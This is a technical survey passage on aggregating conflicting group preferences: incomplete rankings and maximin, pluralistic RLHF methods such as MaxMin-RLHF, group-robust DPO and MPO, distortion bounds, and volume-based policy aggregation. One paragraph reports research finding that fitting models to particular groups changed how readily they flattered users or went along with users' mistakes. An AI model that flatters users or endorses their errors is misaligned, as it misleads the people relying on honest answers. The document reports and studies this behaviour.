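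Comparing A with even models shows where the maximin rule comes from. Over the range from 0.4 to 0.6, A's weighted loss never exceeds 0.316. A therefore ranks at least as high as an even model with a loss of 0.316 under every admissible weighting, and by Consistency it also does so in the complete ranking. But at a weight of 0.6, A is worse than an even model with any loss below 0.316, such as 0.315. The weightings are then not unanimous in A's favour, so by Caution the even model ranks at least as high as A. By continuity, A must tie with the even model at 0.316. By the same argument, C ties with an even model at 0.308, so C ranks above A.

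This result depends mostly on Caution, which is hard to accept in some cases. For example, A is better than an even model with a loss of 0.31 whenever group 2's weight is below about 0.58, which covers more than nine-tenths of the range. Under Caution, however, the complete ranking can't put A above the even model. Gilboa and colleagues call Caution a much more demanding assumption than Consistency, and they acknowledge that many people find it unreasonable to judge an option by its worst case. Minimizing regret violates Caution in this example because it favors A. If we add the even model to the original four, its worst regret is 0.066, while A's is still 0.008.

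If Caution is dropped but the complete ranking still follows a maximin rule, Consistency requires only that the ranking's set of priors lie within the set used for unanimity. A developer could therefore rank models by unanimity over weights from 0.4 to 0.6 but hedge over weights from 0.45 to 0.55. A's worst weighted loss would then be 0.298 and C's 0.299, so even the hedge on losses would select A. If the complete ranking also had to satisfy full Independence, its set would shrink to a single prior.

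Gilboa and colleagues explain why someone might reject full Independence. Suppose two states have unknown probabilities, and one option pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, while the other does the reverse. The person may treat the two options as equal. But an even mixture of them has an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever the probabilities are, so the person may reasonably prefer the mixture to either option. A maximin rule can rank a mixture above both of its parts, which no fixed weighting can do.

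The analogy between states and groups is limited because only one state of the world will occur, while all the groups exist and bear their losses, so disliking unknown probabilities is not a direct reason to protect the group with the highest loss. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) starts from people who may hold different probabilities and who rank options by unanimity, with maximin as the precautionary way to complete the ranking. This is closer to a panel whose members each propose a weighting of the groups. The problem of ties also carries over. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) notes that Consistency allows the complete ranking to treat two options as equal even when the incomplete ranking strictly prefers one, as happens with F and B.

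### Unbeaten models and sometimes-best models

When a ranking is incomplete, "best" can mean either that a model is unbeaten (no other model ranks above it) or that it has the lowest weighted loss under at least one admissible weighting. Over the range from 0.4 to 0.6, A and C are best in both senses.

Suppose the developer also has a model J, with losses of 0.15 for group 1 and 0.43 for group 2, and widens the range for group 2's weight to run from 0.4 to 0.7.

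| Model | Loss at 0.4 | Loss at 0.7 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.244 | 0.352 | 0.026 |
| J | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.028 |

Model A has a lower loss than J at weights below 0.625, and C has a lower loss than J at weights above 0.5. Neither is better than J throughout the range, so J is unbeaten when all weights must agree. However, J is never the best model, because at least one of A and C is better at every weight. J also has the lowest worst-case regret.

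Releasing J is somewhat odd, because each admissible weighting ranks another model above it. But that model differs between weightings, and J protects the developer against choosing the wrong one. A developer who accepts only models that are best under at least one admissible weighting would rule J out and choose between A and C, at the risk of a larger mistake.

Randomizing removes the difficulty if expected loss is all that matters. Using A for half the questions and C for the other half gives an expected loss of 0.15 for group 1, the same as J, and 0.42 for group 2, which is lower than J's. In general, if the admissible set is compact and convex and a model is not best under any weighting in it, then some random mixture of the other models has lower expected loss under every admissible weighting. Option Z, which no weighted sum selects, is the same case without limits on the weights.

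### How does this differ from a Pareto set?

Several methods from the previous section give the developer a Pareto set to choose from, a collection of trained models in which none is better than another for every group. Which models are in the set depends on the search, because another training run might find a model that is better than A for both groups, and A would then drop out. But the judgment that C ranks above B for weights from 0.4 to 0.6 depends only on the losses of those two models, so no new model can overturn it.

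A Pareto-optimal model also doesn't necessarily rank above every model that isn't Pareto-optimal. Among the four models, A is Pareto-optimal and D is not, but the Pareto ranking doesn't put A above D, because D's loss is lower for group 2. D is excluded from the Pareto-optimal set only because B and C are better than it for both groups. To rank A above D, the developer has to accept some limit on the weights.

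Such limits can rule out many candidates. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) shows in a related formal model that even very weak assumptions about how people's well-being compares can narrow the choice to a fairly small part of the Pareto frontier. In the four-model table, restricting the weight to between 0.4 and 0.6 removes B and leaves A and C. If someone can defend the limits, a developer can use search to find candidates and the quasi-ordering to discard those that no reasonable weighting would favour.

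### What the range of weights stands for

Pivato distinguishes two reasons a ranking might be incomplete. There may be a true and complete ranking that we don't know, or there may be no fact about how some cases compare. The same distinction applies to a range of weights. If 0.4 to 0.6 is a forecast of group 2's share of users, better data could narrow it to between 0.4 and 0.5, and A would then rank above C. Regret is also well defined in this case, as how far the released model falls short of the one a correct forecast would have selected. If the range instead reflects a moral question with no single right answer, more data won't determine which model ranks higher, and there is no true weighting to measure regret against.

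People may also disagree about something other than fixed weights. *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) lets a person's relative importance vary from one option to another, so that in one sense people have more say in a decision the more strongly they feel about it. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) studies disagreement about how much inequality matters. From axioms that include the Pareto principle and a preference for transfers from better-off to worse-off people, it derives a set of ways to add up people's welfare. One option is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under all of them.

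The q-fair loss from the section on tempered objectives gives an example. Suppose a panel agrees that the two groups deserve equal reference weights but disagrees on q, which sets how strongly high losses count. Members want values from 0.5 to 4, and model C has the lowest q-fair loss throughout that range, so the panel can choose C without settling its disagreement. If some members wanted q to be 0, A would have the lowest loss at their setting, and the panel could no longer rank A and C.

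## How are language models trained for groups with conflicting preferences?

A language model has to respond to every prompt, even when the people it serves want different responses, whereas a panel comparing finished models can leave some pairs unranked. Training therefore has to resolve the disagreement, and in ordinary RLHF this happens mostly in the reward model.

### How one reward model absorbs disagreement

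In more detail, RLHF usually has three stages:

1. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model.
2. The developer fits a reward model r to people's comparisons. This usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer answer y to answer z with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).
3. The developer trains the language model to maximize its average reward minus β times the KL divergence of its answer probabilities from the reference model's.

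If training could reach the exact optimum, the model would give answer y with probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, X and Y, and the reference model gives each of them half the time. Group 1 supplies 80% of the comparisons and chooses X 90% of the time. Group 2 supplies 20% and chooses X 10% of the time. In the pooled data, X wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, so the reward model scores X 1.05 higher than Y. Reward models fitted to each group separately would score X 2.2 higher than Y for group 1 and 2.2 lower for group 2, so the pooled reward matches neither group's preferences.

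The third stage then exaggerates the result. With β = 0.5, the trained model answers X 89% of the time, and with β = 0.1, it almost always does. Halpern and colleagues warn that this effect turns small errors in combining preferences into large differences in what the model writes.

The outcome also depends on which answers people compare. Suppose now that everyone chooses consistently, with 60% preferring X to Y and 40% preferring Y, so X wins. Then someone adds Y′, a paraphrase of Y that everybody finds slightly worse. Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with Y′, an average of 70%, while X wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Because the fitted reward ranks answers by this average, Y now comes first. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues treat this as a practical problem for reward models.

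### A separate reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a group with distinctive preferences. If φ stands for the parameters of the pooled reward and φᵤ for those of group u's own reward, then

distance between φ and φᵤ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / 4D

where ηᵤ is the group's share of the feedback and D limits the size of the features from which the reward model computes its score. The remaining quantity, ε, measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, it is the distance between their preference probabilities. In the example, that distance is 0.8 for both groups, but 1 − ηᵤ is 0.2 for group 1 and 0.8 for group 2, so the bound is four times as high for the minority.

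From this they derive a lower bound on the alignment gap, which is a group's penalized reward under its own best policy minus its penalized reward under the shared policy. They call the result an impossibility theorem. The alignment gap is a form of regret, and when two groups have different ideal policies, any shared policy leaves at least one of them with some regret. The theorem is therefore an argument against letting each group's share of the feedback determine who bears the regret, and doesn't show that a better objective could remove it.

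Their method first estimates a reward for each group, without asking anyone which group they belong to. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every person to the reward model that best predicts their recorded choices, refits each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle. It then looks for the policy π that solves

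max over π of [ lowest average reward of any group − β × KL(π, π₀) ]

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains briefly on that group's reward alone. This resembles the abrupt switching that Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in an earlier worst-group algorithm. The objective also compares rewards between groups, even though a fitted reward has no natural zero or unit, a problem discussed in the next section. In the example, if we set each group's average reward over the two answers to zero, the solution is to give X and Y equally often.

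The experiments used small models and are now of historical interest. In the first experiment, GPT-2 continued film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews, and the other 20% wanted short ones. These preferences barely conflict, because a review can be both positive and short. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the annotators under different instructions. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. With ten majority users for every minority user, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The estimation procedure sorted all the users into the right groups by its fourth round. The next table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4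 preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's, for whichever group liked the trained model's answers less.

| Simulated groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Second pair | 54.5 | 53.7 | 46.0 |
| Third pair | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The test had only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over training on groups of very unequal size appears in all three pairs and is probably real. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its rewards from equally large groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and the differences there are small enough to be due to chance. Collecting balanced feedback might have achieved most of the gain.

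### Worst-group training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. The formula for the optimal policy can be rearranged to show that the difference in reward between two answers equals β times the difference in their values of log(π/π₀). A developer can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly to predict people's choices.

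Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compute this loss for each group and minimize the highest one. (The method's initials, GRPO, now usually refer to group relative policy optimization, an unrelated algorithm.) The group weights follow the same exponential rule as in group DRO, with a correction so that groups with little data don't fall behind. For convex losses, which include the case of training only a model's last layer, the method has the same guaranteed convergence rate as group DRO.

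Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method identifies the group asking by adding its name or description to the prompt. A sufficiently flexible model could then give each group its preferred answer without compromising. In a proof, Ramesh and colleagues use this to show that the worst-group version of the third RLHF stage has the same solution as the ordinary one. In practice, the groups compete for the model's limited capacity, and their objective protects groups that are rare or hard to learn. It would force a compromise only if the developer removed the group from the prompt. Like other objectives based on raw losses, it also gives a high weight to groups whose members disagree with each other, because no model predicts their choices well.

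In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method lowered the worst group's loss even when the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, where reweighting by group size changes nothing. Ramesh and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, another small model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as preferred and a random alternative as rejected. Over five runs, the method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries, mainly by giving more weight to two countries whose answers the model had predicted badly from the start.

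The data came from real people's opinions, but the setup discarded every minority view within a country. Ramesh and colleagues also report that the method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and their preferences are about equally hard to learn.

### Mixing policies that already exist

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid most of the cost of worst-group training by combining models that a developer has already trained for one preference each. The method follows from the formula for the optimal policy:

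1. The best policy for group k alone is proportional to π₀ × e^(rₖ/β).
2. The best policy for a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with weights λ₁, …, λₘ, is proportional to π₀ × e^((λ₁r₁ + … + λₘrₘ)/β).
3. Since the weights sum to one, the second policy is proportional to π₁^λ₁ × … × πₘ^λₘ, the product of the groups' own policies raised to their weights.

The developer therefore needs only the finished policies and the weights. Wang and colleagues find the weights by hedging. If a policy can be any distribution over answers, the weights they find are the least favourable ones, as in the convex case of group DRO. The penalty also prevents ties between mixtures, so each weighting has exactly one best policy.

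Before hedging, Wang and colleagues normalize the rewards by subtracting from each group's reward the highest penalized reward that any policy could give it. They present this as a way to put rewards on a shared scale, but it also changes the objective from maximizing the worst reward to minimizing the worst regret. The solution is the policy that minimizes the largest KL divergence from any group's own policy. If group 1's policy gives an answer with probability 0.9 and group 2's gives it with probability 0.4, the groups' weights are about 0.46 and 0.54, and the combined policy gives the answer with probability 0.69.

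The main test used Qwen 2.5-7B, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour standing in for groups, and GPT models judged the answers. With a strong penalty, the combined model's lowest win rate against the reference model on any objective was 53.1%, compared with 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF and 50.0% for an equal-weight combination of the three models. With a weak penalty, the lowest win rates were 46.3%, 44.6% and 44.8% respectively, and all three methods made the model less helpful than the reference model. In that case the humour model received almost no weight, apparently because the harmlessness model was already funny enough. The approach also needs more memory, because the developer has to run all the policies together to produce an answer.

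None of these three papers describes a deployed assistant trained with its objective. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments simplify disagreement even more than ordinary RLHF does, because they keep only the majority's choice between each pair of answers before fitting the reward. A 51% majority then has the same effect as a 99% majority.

### How far can comparisons fall short of the best average?

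Counting everyone equally doesn't guarantee a good average result, because a comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 60% of people value answer X at 0.6 and answer Y at 0.5, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. If people always choose the answer they value more, X wins 60% of comparisons, but its average value is 0.36, compared with 0.70 for Y.

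Distortion measures this shortfall. It compares the best average utility any fixed mix of answers could achieve with the average utility of the mix a method learned from comparisons. The first divided by the second gives a ratio, and the method's distortion is the largest that ratio could be, given what people's utilities might be. A ratio of 1 means the learned mix does as well as the best one. In the example, the ratio for X is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

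Inconsistent choices help, because people contradict themselves more often when they care less. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in reward replaced by c times the difference in utility. At c = 4, the 60% majority choose X only 60% of the time, since they barely prefer it, while the other 40% choose Y 98% of the time. Y then wins 63% of all comparisons. In this example, X wins most comparisons only when c exceeds about 16.

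Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, build on a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang from 2025. With one comparison per person and utilities between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (e^c + 1) / (e^c − 1)

This is 1.08 at c = 1, 2.07 at c = 4 and 5.0 at c = 10. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit as the number of comparisons grows. It searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, without fitting a reward.

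Nash learning treats the estimated probabilities that one response is preferred to another as exact. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) instead maximizes the lowest win rate over all probabilities within a chosen KL divergence of the estimates. In five of six configurations of a summarization task, language-model judges preferred the resulting model to one trained with ordinary Nash learning. The method varies the preference probabilities directly instead of varying the groups' weights, and some of the probabilities it considers could not result from any change in the mix of groups. A developer who is unsure only of the mix would therefore hedge against more than necessary.

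### Different answers for overlapping groups

The guarantee for Nash learning covers the average over everyone, so a subgroup can still do badly. Brodkey and colleagues obtain the same guarantee for every group on a list at once by letting the answer depend on which groups a user belongs to. If half the users value only X and half value only Y, any fixed mix of answers has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that chooses answers by group can achieve 1.

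Training is difficult because groups overlap. A user may be young, a parent and an expert, but gets only one answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require 2^K policies, most with hardly any data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps a specialist, which is a mix of answers, and a weight for each group. It blends the specialists for all of a user's groups, then updates those specialists and their weights after each comparison. The number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share.

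A group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite answer and the limit on departing from the reference model permits that answer. The choice of groups matters a great deal because only the general bound applies to groups whose members want different things.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. With six overlapping groups, including ones defined by age, gender and coffee expertise, the highest distortion in any group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. Learning a single mix for everybody raised the average for the population but left some subgroup worse off than serving at random did.

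In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each of 16 personas. The corresponding figures were 1.07, 1.36 and 1.74. The random mix did badly there partly because two of the answers were false. Neither study trained a language model. In both, the only thing learned was how often to serve each of a few fixed options. In the coffee study, the researchers also chose the groups by judgment after examining part of the data.

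### Does fitting each group separately treat them equally?

Developers can also train a separate version of a model for each group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, did this with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They took each group's opinions from Pew surveys and used a language model to turn them into conversational questions and replies. Groups within the same category had the same questions and the same number of training pairs. The researchers measured fit by how often the model favoured the group's most common answer on 265 questions not used in training.

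DPO improved the fit for every group on average over the four models, but it also widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in all five categories. The increase was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status, but could be due to chance for education and income. The fit was already better for Democrats than for Republicans, and it improved more for Democrats, so the gap roughly doubled. Before training, the fit was better for men than for women, but it improved about three times as much for women and ended up better for them.

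The training did more than push the models toward generally popular answers. On questions where groups disagreed, the share of answers matching the target group rose from 29% to 41%, while the share matching another group fell slightly, to 28%.

Separate models avoid a single compromise, but equal effort doesn't produce equal results. Worst-group training would shift effort toward the groups that lag behind. Every group here ended up better off than it started, so the case for that shift depends on valuing equality or giving priority to the worst-served group.

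Zhao and colleagues also found that fitting a model to a group had the side effect of changing how readily it flattered users or went along with their mistakes, even on questions that revealed nothing about the user. The changes differed between groups and included both increases and decreases, so averaging all the measures would have hidden most of them. Two groups whose models fit them equally well may therefore get models that differ in how honestly they answer.

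### Choosing whose feedback to collect

A developer can also favour a group earlier in the process, by spending more of the feedback budget on it. The AI-generated labels that fill the gaps are less accurate for some people than for others. The algorithm that Ding and colleagues propose therefore repeatedly asks for the human label with the highest value of approximately

expected reduction in error × the person's fixed weight × (u + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

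where u measures how accurately the training data already represent that person's preferences. At ρ = 1, the last factor disappears and only the weighted average counts. Lower values of ρ favour people whom the data represent badly, much as a lower exponent does in the power mean. At ρ = −5, the same reduction in error counts about four times as much for someone with u = 0.6 as for someone with u = 0.9. By comparison, the developer's fixed weight for a priority group in the main experiments was only twice the ordinary weight.

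No one knows how much a label will reduce error until it is collected, so the algorithm estimates the reduction from the predictions of three larger language models. Ding and colleagues prove that always collecting the label with the largest estimated gain in welfare maximizes the total estimated gain for a given budget. If the larger models' predictions for a group are wrong, the algorithm may skip the people who most need to be asked.

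With these settings and human labels for 20% of the comparisons, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered 75% to 86% of the difference in predictive quality between training on only AI labels and training on only correct labels. But the "human" labels were the recorded choices of synthetic personas. Ding and colleagues also used real survey answers from four regions, but only to test which labels the algorithm selects, not to train a model.

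## How can policies be combined when rewards have no common scale?

MaxMin-RLHF compares the average rewards of different groups directly, although people's choices don't put their rewards on a common scale. Suppose a household robot can spend its time cooking, cleaning or gardening, and an hour of each is worth 10, 6 and 0 to Ana. She would choose a gamble between an hour of cooking and one of gardening over an hour of cleaning whenever the chance of cooking was above 60%. She would make the same choices if her rewards were 20, 12 and 0, or 15, 11 and 5. Her choices show that the value of cleaning is 60% of the way from gardening to cooking, but not how much the difference between gardening and cooking matters to her compared with anyone else.

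*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Even with unlimited data, a person's choices between gambles determine their total reward for each course of events except for the zero and unit of the scale. Watching someone act optimally reveals less. In Ana's case, it would show only that she likes cooking best.

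If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, noisy comparisons also reveal the size of a difference in reward, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, Ana and Ben might care equally about a choice, but Ana picks the option she prefers 73% of the time, while Ben picks his 88% of the time because he answers more carefully. The fitted difference in reward would then be 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, even though they care equally.

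### Doubling one person's rewards

The table gives the rewards for an hour of each task.

| | Cooking | Cleaning | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Sum if Ben's rewards double | 10 | 16 | 20 |

Cleaning all the time gives the highest sum of rewards. If we double Ben's rewards, gardening all the time gives the highest sum, although neither person's preferences have changed.

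The doubling also changes the maximin policy. With the original rewards, the robot should clean 91% of the time and garden 9%, which gives each person about 5.5. After the doubling, it should clean 71% of the time and cook 29%. The change of unit therefore helps Ben if the developer maximizes the sum, but hurts him under maximin because he now appears better off than Ana.

### Ranking policies by volume

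Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, look for methods that don't depend on each person's zero or unit. Voting rules have this property because they use only people's rankings. But the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so nobody could list and rank them all. The researchers replace the count of policies with a volume:

1. Describe each policy by its state-action occupancy, the share of time it spends in each state taking each action.
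2. Collect all the occupancies that are possible in the environment. The shares can't be negative, they sum to one, and the robot must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These are linear conditions, so the possible occupancies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides.
3. Calculate a person's average reward for a policy by multiplying each share by the reward for that state and action, and adding the results.
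4. Rank the policy for that person by the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies they like less.

The robot has one state and three actions, so the polytope is a triangle with a task at each corner. Ana ranks always cleaning above the policies in 60% of the triangle's area, and Ben ranks it above those in 50%. Doubling someone's rewards or adding a constant to them changes neither figure, because that person still ranks the policies in the same order.

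### Rules based on these ranks

The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, lets each coalition block options in proportion to its size. If 60% of people prefer the same set of policies to the proposed one, and that set takes up slightly more than 40% of the volume, they can block the proposal. The core contains every policy that no coalition can block. Ana or Ben alone can block any policy in the bottom half of their own ranking, and together they can block any policy if another would be better for both. The policies left in the core consist of cleaning with up to 8.7% gardening.

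With a small margin ε added to the volume a coalition needs, the core is never empty. A policy in it can be found by having each of the n people in turn remove the part of the polytope they like least, about 1/n of the original volume. This takes polynomial time, and the number of volume calculations per person grows like log(1/ε). For the ordinary version with a finite list of options, *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of rules that runs from one based only on first choices to the proportional veto core, trading majority power against minority protection.

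Quantile fairness applies maximin to the ranks. A policy is q-quantile fair if everybody likes it at least as much as they like a share q of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves a q of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many people there are. The proof uses the centroid, the average of all points in the polytope. Each person's average reward is linear, so the policies they like less than the centroid lie on one side of a flat cut through it. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that each side of such a cut has at least 1/e of the volume.

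The centroid does not depend on what people want, so the algorithm searches for the highest q that works. For each q, it calculates the reward each person would need and uses linear programming to check whether one policy can provide all of those rewards. In the example, the robot should clean 95% of the time and garden 5%, which ranks above about 55% of policies for each person. Once the required rewards are known, the search takes polynomial time, but calculating them also requires estimating volumes.

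Approval voting counts how many people rank a policy above a threshold, such as 90% of the volume. Everyone can approve the same policy if the threshold is at most 1/e. Above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. The Borda count adds up everyone's ranks, and how hard it is to maximize exactly is an open question. For both rules, Alamdari and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, which searches over both yes-or-no variables and ordinary numbers and often works in practice. A q-quantile fair policy has at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda score, since no rank exceeds one.

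When several policies satisfy one of these rules, the researchers choose the one with the highest total reward. This step does require a common scale, and their theory assumes that each person's rewards range from 0 to 1.

### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. An unvisited warehouse may become risky and then have an incident. Each person cares about certain warehouses. In tests with five people, one person's penalties for incidents could be up to 20 times as heavy as another's. With ten people, they could be up to 40 times as heavy. The researchers estimated the ranks from 500,000 random policies instead of calculating exact volumes.

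The results were scored after each person's reward was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index is 0 when everyone's rescaled reward is equal, and a higher geometric mean is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Maximin | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, 80% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
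| Approval, 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Quantile fairness gave the most equal results, and its advantage was clear with ten people. In that case, its geometric mean was slightly lower than the Borda count's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The comparison with the sum and maximin is less informative because those two rules used the original, unequally scaled rewards. It shows that mixing scales can do a lot of harm, but not that volumes are better than rescaling everyone's rewards before taking the sum or the maximin, which would have required less computation.

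### Rescaling rewards or multiplying them

To rescale a person's rewards, a developer finds the best and worst policies for that person, subtracts the worst policy's average reward, and divides by the difference between the two policies' average rewards. This requires solving two ordinary optimization problems per person, without computing any volumes. Maximin on the rescaled rewards is the same as relative improvement with each person's worst policy as the baseline. Rescaling stops people from gaining influence just by reporting larger numbers, but it doesn't stop them from gaining influence by misreporting in other ways.

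Another option is to maximize the product of people's rewards, the Nash welfare. Doubling Ben's rewards doubles the product for every policy, so the choice stays the same. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a result by Kaneko and Nakamura from 1979 to policies. They prove that, apart from transformations that preserve its order, the product is the only measure that satisfies four axioms:

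- Pareto optimality: a policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody scores higher.
- Anonymity: swapping people's names changes nothing.
- Continuity: if one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score.
- Independence: the order of two policies depends only on the ratio between each person's rewards under them.

The independence axiom explains why the choice of units doesn't matter but the choice of zero does, since adding a constant to someone's rewards changes their ratios. Mandal and Gan fix the zero in advance by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, maximizing the product of people's rewards gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy, which is a weak guarantee when n is large.

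If the environment is known, a developer can efficiently find the policy with the highest product of people's rewards. If it is unknown, Mandal and Gan's lower bound on the total shortfall during learning contains the factor (H/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of people and H is the number of steps in each round. Much of this growth with n reflects the unit of measurement rather than the difficulty of learning, because they measure the shortfall in the product of rewards, which can itself be as large as Hⁿ.

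*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses the product as the objective for learning from several users' comparisons. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on two-player games, subtracts each player's lowest payoff before multiplying. The result then depends on each player's worst available outcome instead of on where zero was originally set on their payoff scale.

### Where does the new scale come from?

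The next table compares the rules under four changes to the robot example. The first doubles Ben's rewards, and the second adds 10 to each of them. The third lists gardening as two tasks, weeding and watering, with the same rewards as before. The fourth adds a task, pulling up Ben's flowers, which is worth 0 to Ana and −10 to Ben. In each case, the robot cleans for the rest of the time.

| Rule | Original | Ben's rewards doubled | 10 added to Ben's | Gardening split | Flower task added |
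|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | Only cleaning | 100% gardening | Only cleaning | Only cleaning | Only cleaning |
| Maximin | 9% gardening | 29% cooking | 100% cooking | 9% gardening | 9% gardening |
| Highest product | Only cleaning | Only cleaning | 75% cooking | Only cleaning | Only cleaning |
| Maximin after rescaling | 9% gardening | 9% gardening | 9% gardening | 9% gardening | 23% cooking |
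| Quantile fairness | 5% gardening | 5% gardening | 5% gardening | 31% gardening | 4% cooking |

A rule that doesn't use people's original scales has to get a scale from the set of available policies. Rescaling uses each person's best and worst outcomes under those policies. If the robot becomes able to pull up the flowers, Ben's worst outcome becomes much worse, so the difference between cooking and gardening becomes small on his new scale. The robot then does more cooking, which he dislikes, even though no sensible policy would pull up the flowers.

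Quantile fairness gets its scale from the volume, which depends on how the developer describes the environment. After the split, the average policy spends half its time gardening instead of a third. Always cleaning therefore falls from 50% to 25% in Ben's ranking and rises from 60% to 84% in Ana's, so Ben gets more gardening under the rule to compensate. The paraphrased answer in the previous section similarly changed the winner of a Borda count. This is a serious objection to using volume, because two developers could list the robot's actions differently without disagreeing about anything that matters to Ana or Ben.

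Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) respond in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* by replacing volume with a chosen probability distribution over the options. In one example, a language model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. If the options are measured by the model's own probabilities, even a small minority can veto the insults, because the insults make up only 1% of the total. The chosen distribution determines how much influence each coalition has, so, as Chooi and colleagues say, people need to find it broadly acceptable.

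### Intensity of preference

Volume-based ranks also don't reflect how strongly people feel. If Ana merely enjoys home cooking, but Ben will fall ill unless the robot tends his medicinal plants, their ranks can be the same as if both had mild preferences. Rescaling has the same problem because it treats the difference between each person's best and worst policies as equally important.

Chooi and colleagues show that the probability distribution over options can restore information about how strongly people prefer them. If options that people value more get a higher probability, a larger coalition is needed to veto them. But this requires numerical utilities, and the researchers scale each person's utilities to the same total. The method therefore captures how strongly a person feels about one option relative to another, but still not how much the whole decision matters to Ben compared with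 Ana.

When rewards already share a unit, a developer has less reason to discard it. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies a simulated taxi system based on New York trip records. Its fairness measures compare participants' rewards directly, and its method remains practical when there are many participants.

### From small environments to language models

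Alamdari and colleagues say that their approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, so a developer can't write down the polytope, let alone measure its volume.

Sampling avoids some of this difficulty. Chooi and colleagues choose one statement for a population by drawing a set of statements from a language model and repeatedly asking a randomly chosen person to remove the one they like least, until one is left. The number of statements needed grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed departure from the exact veto core, but doesn't depend on the size of the population.

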